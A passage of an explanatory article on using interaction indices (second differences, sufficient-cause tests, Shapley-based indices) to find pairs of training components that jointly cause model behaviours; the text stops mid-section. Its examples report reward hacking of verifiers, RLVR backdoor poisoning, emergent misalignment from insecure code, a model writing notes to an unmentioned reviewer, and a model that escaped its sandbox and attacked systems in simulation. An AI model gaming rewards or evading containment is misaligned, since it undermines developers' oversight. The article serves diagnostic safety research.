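# Interaction indices for finding pairs of training components that jointly cause a behavior

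## Training components and how a behavior depends on them

An interaction index is a number that measures how much two or more parts of a system jointly contribute to an outcome, beyond what each contributes separately. In AI training, the parts are the datasets, practice tasks and reward signals, and the outcome is something the finished model does, such as cheating on programming tasks. An unwanted behavior sometimes comes from a single part, but it can also appear only when two or more parts are used in the same training. A developer would naturally start by looking for a single cause, and checking the parts one at a time can miss a joint one.

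### Post-training, environments and verifiers

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely. Training can have many components. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open model for which NVIDIA assembled more than a dozen kinds of fine-tuning data, including about 135,000 safety examples and 370,000 conversations in which an agent works at a computer terminal. Other language models wrote most of the answers in this data. One RL stage then covered every available task type at once, from mathematics and web search to office work. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialist models to act as teachers for the main one.

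The tasks in RL come from environments. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier, the program that assigns the reward. In the sorting environment, the generator draws an array of numbers, the template puts it in a prompt to sort the numbers, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. The Sudoku verifier checks the answer against the rules of the puzzle, so it needs no stored solution. Zeng and colleagues built 400 such environments and trained models on all of them jointly.

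RL trains a model to produce whatever the verifier accepts, which may differ from what the developer wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states this problem formally for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a prompt x and an answer y, the verifier assigns a reward R(x, y) of 0 or 1, and an indicator c(x, y) equals 1 only if the answer is correct. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then c ≤ R, and the cases where R = 1 and c = 0 are wrong answers that earn full reward. Training maximizes the average of R. Since c is not in the objective, an accepted wrong answer counts as much as a correct one.

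A verifier can easily leave room for cheating. NVIDIA's verifier for software engineering ran hidden tests on the code the model submitted. The model could have cheated by finding the reference solution in the repository's later history, so NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

A faulty environment can also teach habits that spread to other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls environments that allow cheating, or that no honest attempt can solve, "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behavior. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. During a freeze that began in April,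 Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) to misconfiguration. Faults can also be deliberate. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a hidden unsafe behavior, with negligible effect on the model's general performance.

### Runs, contexts and the subset function

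A component is a unit of training that a developer can include or leave out as a whole: a dataset, an environment or a single reward signal. A run is one complete training of a model on a chosen set of components, followed by a measurement of the behavior. N is the full set of components, and S is any subset of it. The subset function v(S) is the measured amount of the behavior after training on S, for instance the percentage of test tasks on which the model cheats. The effect of a component may depend on its context T, the set of other components present when someone measures that effect.

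Values of v come from training runs, because reading the data does not predict them reliably. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would produce a given failure, such as sycophancy. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built forecaster, which combined a model's reading of the data with base rates from earlier runs, scored 0.80. That is good enough to help choose which runs to do, but not to replace them, and the result covers only supervised fine-tuning.

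A single run gives a noisy reading of v(S), since the random seed also affects what a model learns. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known behavior through RL and tried to trace it to individual rollouts (single attempts at a task). The attributions changed from seed to seed once the analysis controlled for text fluency. It is safer to treat v(S) as an average over several runs on the same set.

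The definition still doesn't specify what happens to a component's training time when a developer drops it. The developer can either shorten training or keep its length the same and give the time to the remaining components. Suppose a full run consists of 300 steps, 100 in each of three environments A, B and C. Only A rewards a certain verbal tic, and every 100 steps in A raise the tic's frequency by 10 percentage points. B and C don't affect it.

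| Components in the run | Steps in A if training shrinks | v(S) | Steps in A if the rest fill the budget | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A, B | 100 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| A, C | 100 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| A | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| any set without A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the shrink rule, where training shrinks when a component is dropped, dropping C changes nothing. Under the fill rule, where the other components fill the budget, dropping C raises the tic from 10 to 15, so C appears to suppress a habit it has nothing to do with. The fill rule also makes B and C appear to have a joint effect, because dropping either one alone adds 5 points but dropping both adds 20. Under the shrink rule, a behavior that needs a lot of training of any kind will seem to depend on every component. Which rule fits depends on the decision being made. The fill rule suits a developer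 who would use the freed compute on the other environments. That developer must also decide what the empty set means, since no component remains to fill the budget. The usual choice is the model before this stage of training.

Zeng and colleagues draw each new problem from a uniformly chosen environment, so with a fixed number of steps their setup follows the fill rule. With 400 environments, dropping one raises the share of each of the others by only a quarter of a percent, while dropping half doubles it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of rule matters little for small removals but a lot for large ones. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they removed 20% of the examples, it made almost no difference whether they shortened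 the training or repeated some of the remaining data to keep its length. When they kept only 1%, short training induced little misalignment, but repeating the most influential 1% up to the full number of updates brought most of it back.

### Testing one component at a time

The simplest test of a component i is leave-one-out, which compares training on all components with training on all except i. The effect is v(N) − v(N without i). The add-one test compares training on i alone with a baseline with none of the components, which gives v({i}) − v(∅). Both tests measure v(T with i) − v(T), where the context T contains all the other components in leave-one-out and is empty in the add-one test.

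*LatentGym* (2026) uses a leave-one-out procedure with four real environments, including hangman and a word-ladder game. To measure transfer to new tasks, the researchers trained a model on each set of three environments for about 650 steps, then compared it with the untrained base model on the fourth. To trace a behavior, one would run the same trainings but compare each resulting model with one trained on all four environments.

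The two tests can give very different results. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that RL on all 21 of its environments at once gave stable gains, whereas RL on a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. An add-one test would therefore attribute regressions to an environment even though they do not appear when that environment is part of the full mix.

### The goblin case

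Tracing a behavior to one component can work well. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a single reward signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained the creature words with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

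This compared scores rather than training runs. A stricter test retrains the model without the suspect signal and keeps everything else the same. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this test to a trait that passes to a model through the scores of a judge (another model that grades its outputs). The paper has two judges score every output and splits the reward into the average of the two scores and a remainder that reflects their difference. The remainder made up only a few percent of the reward's variance, but training without it removed the transfer in both settings tested. OpenAI reports no such run for the goblins, although its evidence points strongly to the Nerdy reward.

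How the habit spread is less certain. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, and adds that outputs showing the habit can end up in later fine-tuning data, making it even more common. It did find many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI says only that later training "can" spread a rewarded habit, "especially if" developers reuse the outputs, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes.

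So the claim that the spread needed both the reward and the reused outputs is an interpretation. The parallel rise with and without the prompt is some evidence against it, because it suggests that the reward could spread the habit to responses without the prompt, though earlier rounds of reuse may already have primed the model. A training run that kept the Nerdy reward but filtered the creature words out of the fine-tuning data would provide strong evidence either way. OpenAI describes no such run, and its remedy removed the reward and filtered the data together, so any later decline in goblins would not show how much each change contributed.

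### The choice of unit

OpenAI could pinpoint the cause because it examined individual reward signals. Had it treated all personality training as one component, it would have identified only something much larger, most of it presumably harmless. The bad-advice experiments show how much an analysis can also miss by dividing a dataset too coarsely. Paulo and colleagues gave every training example an influence score, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how far that example pushes the model towards harmful answers. They then removed different fifths of the data and retrained, with 12 seeds for each experiment.

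The model trained on all the bad advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. All of the examples were bad advice, so a developer who labeled the dataset "harmful" and cut a fifth of it could have made the model better or worse, depending on which fifth they removed.

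However, a model trained only on low-scoring examples also became misaligned, though less so than one trained on high-scoring examples. An add-one test would therefore show that the low-scoring examples cause misalignment, while a leave-one-out test would show that they reduce it. Both results are correct in their own context, but neither describes the examples' effect in general.

Smaller units give more precise answers but leave many more components to test. They also do not help with every kind of cause. For example, an influence score assigns one number to each example, and Paulo and colleagues note that their method gives no information about interactions between types of examples.

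Anthropic has run into cases where a single cause is hard to find. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more than the model from before that training did. Because the experiment compares all 80 environments with none, it can't be used to determine whether a few caused the behavior, each contributed a little, or some mattered only in combination with others. In a later assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of one model's tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, but could not identify a single root cause. The tendency did not grow over the course of RL, and adding more alignment environments reduced it. Those findings are consistent with a cause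 outside RL, many small contributions, or a combination of components. When no single component explains a behavior, a developer has to consider groups of components, and needs a way to distinguish a group that produces the behavior jointly from one whose members' separate effects merely add up.

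## What it means for two components to cause a behavior together

Two components have separate effects if each changes the behavior by the same amount whether or not the other is present. Checking this takes four runs: one with both components, one with each of them alone, and one with neither. Call the components i and j, and keep the context T the same in all four runs. Without j, adding i changes the behavior by v(T with i) − v(T). With j, adding i changes it by v(T with i and j) − v(T with j). The second difference is the effect of i with j minus its effect without j:

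v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The formula is symmetric in i and j, so each pair has one second difference per context. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks after training on T alone, 10% with i added, 7% with j added, and 30% with both. Separately, i adds 8 percentage points and j adds 5, so adding both would give 15% if their effects were additive. The actual rate is 30%, so the second difference is 15 percentage points.

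### Four patterns

The simplest case has two components A and B, no others, and a behavior that is either absent (0) or present (1). If the behavior is absent without A and B, the second difference can differ from zero in only four ways:

- Both are needed. A teaches the model to find the files that hold the tests and B teaches it to overwrite files, so it cheats by rewriting tests only after training on both.
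- Either suffices. A and B have the same flaw in their verifiers, and each alone teaches the model to exploit it.
- They cancel. A rewards very short answers and B very long ones. Each alone makes answers unusual in length, but together they produce answers of normal length.
- One masks the other. A teaches a bad habit, and B prevents it.

The table shows what someone would see for each pattern when testing one component at a time. A component's main effect is the average effect of including it when the other component is present half the time.

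| Pattern | Neither | A | B | Both | Add-one effect (A, B) | Leave-one-out effect (A, B) | Main effect (A, B) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| They cancel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| B masks A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | ½, −½ | −1 |

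Leave-one-out detects a pair when both components are needed, because removing either one stops the behavior. But it gives zero to each of two redundant sources, because the other still produces the behavior. Adding one component at a time detects redundant sources but gives zero to each component of a jointly needed pair. With only two components, the second difference equals either component's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one effect, so a developer who has run both tests can already calculate it.

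Main effects don't distinguish the patterns either. They are the same for a jointly needed pair and a redundant pair. They are zero for a pair that cancels, so a search that assumes heredity (that interacting components also have main effects) would miss that pair. The second difference is −1 for both redundancy and masking, so telling those two apart requires the four values.

### Redundant and complementary sources

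Training data often contains redundant examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that two near-duplicate examples can each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Methods that score a group by summing its members' scores count the shared effect twice. When the researchers used such scores to pick training data for small image classifiers, the top-scoring examples came from only a few classes, and the resulting models did worse than those trained on randomly chosen data. Heo and colleagues also prove that, for a simple classifier, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but complementary (worth more together than separately) if their labels differ, because examples with different labels together show where the boundary between the classes lies.

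Both kinds of dependence can also occur in the same task. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a task in which a small model must chain three operations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups of training data that teach different operations are complementary, because answering a question requires all three, while groups that teach the same operation are redundant.

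A smaller version shows how badly testing one component at a time can fail. Suppose a behavior needs two skills. Components 1 and 2 each teach the first skill, and components 3 and 4 each teach the second. Let z₁ be 1 if component 1 is in the run and 0 if not, and likewise for the others. Then

v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

Each bracket equals 1 if at least one of its two components is present. Training on all four components produces the behavior. Removing any one of them doesn't change the behavior, because its substitute remains. Training on any one alone doesn't produce it, because the other skill is missing. All four components therefore score zero on both tests, even though together they fully cause the behavior.

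### From a nonzero difference to a joint cause

A developer who finds a nonzero second difference might reason as follows:

1. The second difference of A and B is not zero.
2. The four runs differ only in whether they include A and B.
3. If A and B acted separately, their effects on the rate would add up.
4. Therefore, A and B act together.

We need repeated runs to establish that the second difference is not zero, because noise between runs can produce a nonzero value by chance. The other two premises can be false even with unlimited data.

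A fixed training budget violates the assumption that the runs differ only in A and B. In the verbal-tic example, only A affects the tic, but the fill rule made B and C appear to have a joint effect. When A is present, the second difference of B and C is 10 − 15 − 15 + 30 = +10 points. With no other components, the second difference of A and B is 15 − 30 − 0 + 0 = −15 points, as if B partly masked A. Both apparent interactions come from dilution, since each added environment takes training steps away from A. Under the shrink rule, both second differences are zero.

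Dilution matters less in large mixes. If the context contains n environments including A, all with equal shares, two irrelevant environments have a false second difference of 60 / (n(n + 1)(n + 2)) points in this example, which is 10 points for n = 1 but less than 0.01 for n = 20. A developer can also replace a dropped component with neutral filler tasks, so that every other component keeps its number of steps. Truly neutral filler is hard to find, because even ordinary chat data can suppress a behavior.

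### Scales and ceilings

Whether two components' effects add up depends on the scale used to measure the behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts after training on neither component, 5% after training on either one alone, and 15% after training on both. In raw rates, the second difference is 15 − 5 − 5 + 1 = +6 points, so the components reinforce each other on this scale. Statisticians often analyze rates as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In log-odds, separate effects would add up to a joint rate of about 21.5%. The actual rate of 15% is lower, so the second difference is negative (−0.44) and the components weaken each other's effects.

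The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale in real data too. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use lung cancer figures from a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The second difference is about +3 percentage points in raw risk, but negative in log-odds. They also note that if both exposures have an effect, they must interact on at least one of two scales, risk differences or risk ratios. Reporting that two components interact on some scale therefore adds little to reporting that both have an effect.

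A good reason to prefer raw rates to ratios here is that a developer cares about how many more outputs will be harmful, and raw rates measure that. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate the difference with a hypothetical drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale, but 100 doses cure three additional people in the first group and six in the second.

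The scale matters only when a component pushes the behavior in the same direction with and without the other. If A raises the behavior without B and lowers it with B, the reversal appears on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol describe a test for such a reversal that uses two 90% confidence intervals, one for the effect of A without B and one for its effect with B. If one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below, the reversal is significant at the 5% level. An interaction is also independent of scale if A has no effect in one of the two conditions, and these two cases cover all four patterns in the table.

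A related problem is that rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose A alone triggers the behavior on a random 70% of prompts and B alone triggers it on an independently drawn 60%. If neither affects the other, together they trigger it on 88%, and the second difference is −42 points. In general, two independent causes with rates a and b have a second difference of −ab if the behavior never occurs without them. This is negligible for rare behaviors (a quarter of a point if both rates are 5%) but large for common ones, so a negative second difference at high rates is weak evidence that the components affect each other.

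A floor can have the opposite effect. Suppose each of two environments adds 0.6 to a hidden tendency, and the model cheats only when the tendency exceeds 1. The effects on the tendency add up, but the model cheats only when both environments are present. I would still call this a joint cause, whatever the mechanism, because removing either environment stops the cheating.

### A stricter test

Even in raw rates, a positive second difference does not show that two components ever produce the behavior. Suppose the context already causes the behavior, and A and B are redundant safety datasets, each of which removes it. The rate is 1 with neither dataset and 0 with A, B or both, so the second difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. Two components that cause the behavior only together also have a second difference of +1.

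Epidemiologists have a test that rules this out. It builds on a model of causation in which an outcome occurs whenever all the parts of some "sufficient cause" are present. A house fire might need both a spark and a gas leak, for example. Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins introduced the test in 2007 and 2008 to find out whether two exposures ever belong to the same sufficient cause. They call this a sufficient-cause interaction. It exists if, for at least some individuals, the outcome would occur with both exposures but not with either one alone. The test is whether

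v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) > 0

If the behavior's rate with both components exceeds the sum of its rates with each alone, some cases must need both, and the excess is a lower bound on their share. Unlike the second difference, this excess does not add back v(T). The bound holds because any case that shows the behavior with both components but doesn't need both also shows it with at least one of them alone, so the share of such cases can't exceed the sum of the two single rates.

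In the example with rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 15%, the excess is 5 points, so between 5% and 15% (the joint rate) of cases need both components. For smoking and asbestos, the excess is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88 points. If nothing else distinguished the exposed groups, at least 2.88% of people would get lung cancer if exposed to both but not if exposed to only one. The conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between raw rates and log-odds, because the test counts cases. Relatedly, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* says that the difference in raw risk is the only effect measure whose variation is logically linked to two factors acting together in an individual.

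A case in medicine is a person, while a case in training can be a test prompt together with a random seed that fixes every random choice in training the model and sampling its answer. Each case then has four possible outcomes, one for each set of components. A developer does not need to observe all four for the same seed, because the test uses only average rates. However, the prompts and seeds must come from the same distribution in all four conditions.

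VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, set out the assumptions:

- Each case has a fixed outcome for each combination of exposures. Training is rarely this reproducible, but VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, prove that the same test works when outcomes are partly random. As *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains, their version gives each sufficient cause a random variable that determines whether it is in fact sufficient on a given occasion.
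- One case's exposures do not affect another's outcome. Separate training runs satisfy this unless outputs from one model end up in another's training data, as may have happened with the goblins.
- Nothing else distinguishes the groups being compared. Epidemiologists have to adjust for such differences, whereas a developer chooses the components and can avoid them.

If neither component ever prevents the behavior in any case, an ordinary positive second difference is enough to show that the two cause it together. VanderWeele and Knol consider this assumption plausible for smoking and lung cancer, but not for alcohol and stroke, because alcohol may protect some people. The assumption is risky for training data because, in the bad-advice experiments, the examples with the lowest influence scores caused misalignment by themselves but reduced it in the full dataset.

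Dilution is also less likely to produce a false positive under the stricter test. For B and C in the verbal-tic example, the test gives 10 − 15 − 15 = −20, so they do not count as a joint cause. But the test can still mislead if the diluted component is a safeguard. Adding two irrelevant environments might leave so few steps for safety training that a behavior returns, although adding either one alone would not. Both additions are then needed for the behavior under that training rule, but their content is harmless, and the remedy is to restore the safety training.

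A negative result does not rule out joint causation. If A and B each produce the behavior in 30% of cases and together in 50%, the test is negative, but those rates are compatible with either none or all of the 50% needing both components. Lee (2017) explains in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* that such data can bound the amount of joint causation but cannot determine it exactly. The test therefore suits behaviors that are rare with either component alone and much more common with both.

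### One pair, several behaviors

Whether two components act together also depends on which behavior the developer measures. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat data, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question with and without a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

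On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every mixture up to 90% insecure code, and GPT-4.1 did so less than 2.1% of the time. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. The rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues cite rates for GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone of 20% on ordinary questions and 65% on questions altered to suggest a coding context. Count a behavior as present if it occurs in more than 10% of answers, and assume that benign data alone causes no misalignment. GPT-4o then gives three different results for the same pair:

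| Behavior | Neither | Insecure code | Benign data | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned on standard questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Misaligned with coding prompts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misaligned with coding prompts but not on standard questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Benign data masks the misalignment that insecure code causes when the model is tested on the standard questions. With coding prompts, insecure code produces misalignment with or without benign data. Misalignment that a standard evaluation would miss requires both components, because insecure code creates it and benign data hides it.

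The 10% cutoff affects the result. In raw rates, benign data does weaken the behavior under coding prompts, from 65% to 25% at the 90% mixture, though this comparison is rough because the coding prompts may have differed. This 40-point drop is about twice the drop of about 20 points on standard questions. But the relative drop is smaller under coding prompts, where more than a third of the misalignment remains, compared with at most a fiftieth on standard questions.

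Dilution can't easily explain the result. Replacing only a tenth of the insecure code with benign data removes nearly all the misalignment on standard questions, whereas dropping a random fifth of the data in the bad-advice experiments hardly changed the misalignment rate. On some questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose, and the researchers trained additional models to confirm that this was not noise. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to cues such as code templates. Benign data counteracts the general change but leaves much of the cue-dependent change in place.

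The cue can also come from within one kind of data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

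The order of training also matters. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, far fewer than after training on a mixture of the two. Both procedures use the same two components, so v(S) is well defined only if the developer also fixes how the components are combined.

### Dependence on context

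A second difference describes a pair in one context, and the other components can change it completely. Take the behavior that needs two skills, with two components teaching each. There are four possible contexts for each pair:

| Pair | No other components | One other component | Both other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (different skills) | +1 | 0 with either | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (same skill) | 0 | −1 with either | −1 |

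Components 1 and 3 cause the behavior together when no other components are present, but their second difference is zero once a substitute for either is present. Components 1 and 2 show no redundancy on their own, because neither can produce the behavior without the second skill. A developer who tested pairs only in isolation would therefore find that 1 and 3 are complementary but miss that 1 and 2 are redundant, and testing only in the full mix would give the opposite result.

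An interaction index averages a pair's interaction over contexts into one number. With equal weights, components 1 and 3 score +¼ and components 1 and 2 score −¾. If all the weight goes to the full mix, the scores are 0 and −1.

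## The Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices

The best-known interaction indices take their context weights from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here, the members are training components and the earnings are v(S), the amount of the behavior.

### The Shapley value

Shuffle the n components into a random order and add them one at a time, starting from none. At each step, credit the change in v to the component just added. The Shapley value of a component is its average credit over all possible orders. The order only determines which sets to compare. It is not a training schedule, and each v(S) still comes from training on all of S together. As a formula, the Shapley value of i is

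φ(i) = Σ [t!(n − t − 1)! / n!] · [v(T with i) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of other components, and t is the number of components in T. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the components of T come before i. Since i is equally likely to be in any position, every context size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight.

In the earlier example, the behavior needs two skills. Components 1 and 2 each teach the first, and components 3 and 4 each teach the second. Leave-one-out and add-one tests gave zero for all four. But when the components are added in a random order, one of them always completes the pair of skills and gets a credit of 1. The four components play equivalent roles, so each has a Shapley value of ¼.

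The usual argument for this rule lists properties, called axioms, that a fair division should have. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that the Shapley value is the only rule with these four:

- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two measurements, the values are the same weighted sum of the values for each.
- Dummy: a component that adds the same amount in every context has that amount as its value.
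- Symmetry: relabeling the components does not change their values.
- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total change from training on everything.

Linearity lets a developer compute values separately for each test prompt and then average them, although this fails after a conversion to log-odds. The dummy axiom ensures that irrelevant components get zero interaction only under the shrink rule, because dilution under the fill rule makes their effects depend on which other components are present.

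Shapley values do not show which components work together, because four components that each add ¼ independently would have the same values as the four in the two-skill example.

### The Shapley interaction index

Owen proposed an index for pairs in 1972, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later. It averages the second difference of i and j, written D(T) here, over contexts:

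I(i, j) = Σ [t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · D(T)

The weights come from a random ordering of the n components in which i and j count as one item. The second difference is taken in the context of the components that come before the pair. The pair is equally likely to land in any of n − 1 positions, so every context size from 0 to n − 2 again gets the same total weight.

In the two-skill example there are three context sizes, each weighted ⅓. For components 1 and 3, the second differences at these sizes are 1, 0 and 0, so the index is ⅓. For components 1 and 2, they are 0, −1 and −1, so the index is −⅔. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) explains that, roughly, a positive index means the pair acts like a minimum, where both components are needed, and a negative index means it acts like a maximum, where either is enough.

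The same construction works for larger groups. For three components, the index averages the third difference, which is how much the second difference of two of them changes when the third joins the context. For a group of s components, a context of t components has weight t!(n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!.

In 1999, Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the index from axioms in three steps:

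1. Linearity and the dummy axiom imply that the index of a pair is a weighted sum of its second differences. In this version of the dummy axiom, a component that adds the same amount everywhere has no interaction with any other.
2. Symmetry implies that the weight of a context depends only on its size.
3. A recursive axiom then ties the index of a pair to the values of single components. If those are Shapley values, only one index remains.

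Under the recursive axiom, the interaction of i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its value when j is absent. We can check this for components 1 and 3. If 3 is always present, the behavior occurs if 1 or 2 is present, so each has a value of ½. If 3 is absent, the behavior occurs only if 4 is present together with 1 or 2, so 4 has a value of ⅔, and 1 and 2 have ⅙ each. The difference for component 1 is ½ − ⅙ = ⅓, which matches the index.

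An equivalent version treats i and j as a single component. The merged component's value equals i's value when j is absent, plus j's value when i is absent, plus their interaction (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2007, *Derivative of functions over lattices*). For example, merging components 1 and 3 gives a value of ⅙ + ⅙ + ⅓ = ⅔.

The recursive axiom is less obviously desirable than the others. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal call it "tailor-made" and derive the same index from a more natural condition. If a group of components has no effect unless all of them are present, the group behaves like a single component, so the interaction among its members should equal the value of that component.

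### The Shapley-Taylor index

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency once pairs are included, because the Shapley values of single components already add up to v(N) − v(∅) and the pair scores are added to that total. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) defines an index that keeps efficiency but drops the recursive axiom.

Their index requires choosing the largest group size to score, k. With k = 1 it is the Shapley value. With k = 2, a single component's score is v({i}) − v(∅), which is its add-one effect. For a pair, shuffle all n components without merging any, and take the second difference in the context of the components that come before both i and j. Averaging over orders gives

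J(i, j) = Σ [2 · t!(n − t − 1)! / n!] · D(T)

The Shapley-Taylor context stops growing as soon as either member of the pair appears, so on average it contains a third of the other components, compared with half for the Shapley interaction index. The total weight on contexts of size t is 2(n − 1 − t) / (n(n − 1)), which decreases linearly in t.

With four components, sizes 0, 1 and 2 have weights of ½, ⅓ and ⅙. In the two-skill example, each of the four pairs with different skills therefore scores ½, and each of the two pairs with the same skill scores −½. Single components score zero. The scores sum to 4 · ½ − 2 · ½ = 1, the full amount of the behavior, as efficiency requires.

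Efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom still leave many possible indices, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom. If a behavior appears only when every member of some group is present, this axiom assigns zero to any smaller group within it that has fewer than k members. With k = 2, single components score zero for a behavior that needs two or more, and its full value is divided among pairs. This includes behaviors that need three components, because the triple has no score of its own. Setting k = 3 would give the triple its own score but would require computing many more scores.

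The name comes from a Taylor series. Let g(x) be the average amount of the behavior when each component has an independent probability x of being in the run. Then g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N), and Taylor's theorem gives

g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − x) g″(x) dx

When x is very small, a run almost never has more than one component, so g′(0) is the sum of the add-one effects. These are the single scores. Let D̄(x) be a pair's average second difference when every other component is present with probability x. The second derivative g″(x) is twice the sum of D̄(x) over all pairs, so each pair's share of the integral is

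J(i, j) = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − x) D̄(x) dx

The pair scores therefore split the remainder of the series, which is the part the add-one effects don't explain. Grabisch and Roubens prove a similar formula for the Shapley interaction index, which is the integral of D̄(x) without the factor 2(1 − x).

### Möbius coefficients and behaviors that need several components

Any subset function v can be written as a sum of terms, one for each group R of components, where each term adds a weight a(R) if all of R is present. Thus v(S) is the sum of a(R) over every group R contained in S. The weight a(R) is called the Möbius coefficient of R. Conversely, a(S) is the sum of v(L) over the subsets L of S that omit an even number of S's components, minus the sum over those that omit an odd number. For a pair S, a(S) is the second difference in the empty context.

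In the two-skill example, multiplying out the formula for v gives a coefficient of +1 for each pair with different skills, −1 for each triple, +1 for the full set of four, and 0 for all other groups. The negative coefficients correct for double counting when a run contains two sources of the same skill.

The indices are linear, so we only need to know how each one scores a single such term. Suppose a behavior appears exactly when t particular components are all present, and i and j are two of them. Their second difference is 1 if the context contains the other t − 2 components and 0 otherwise.

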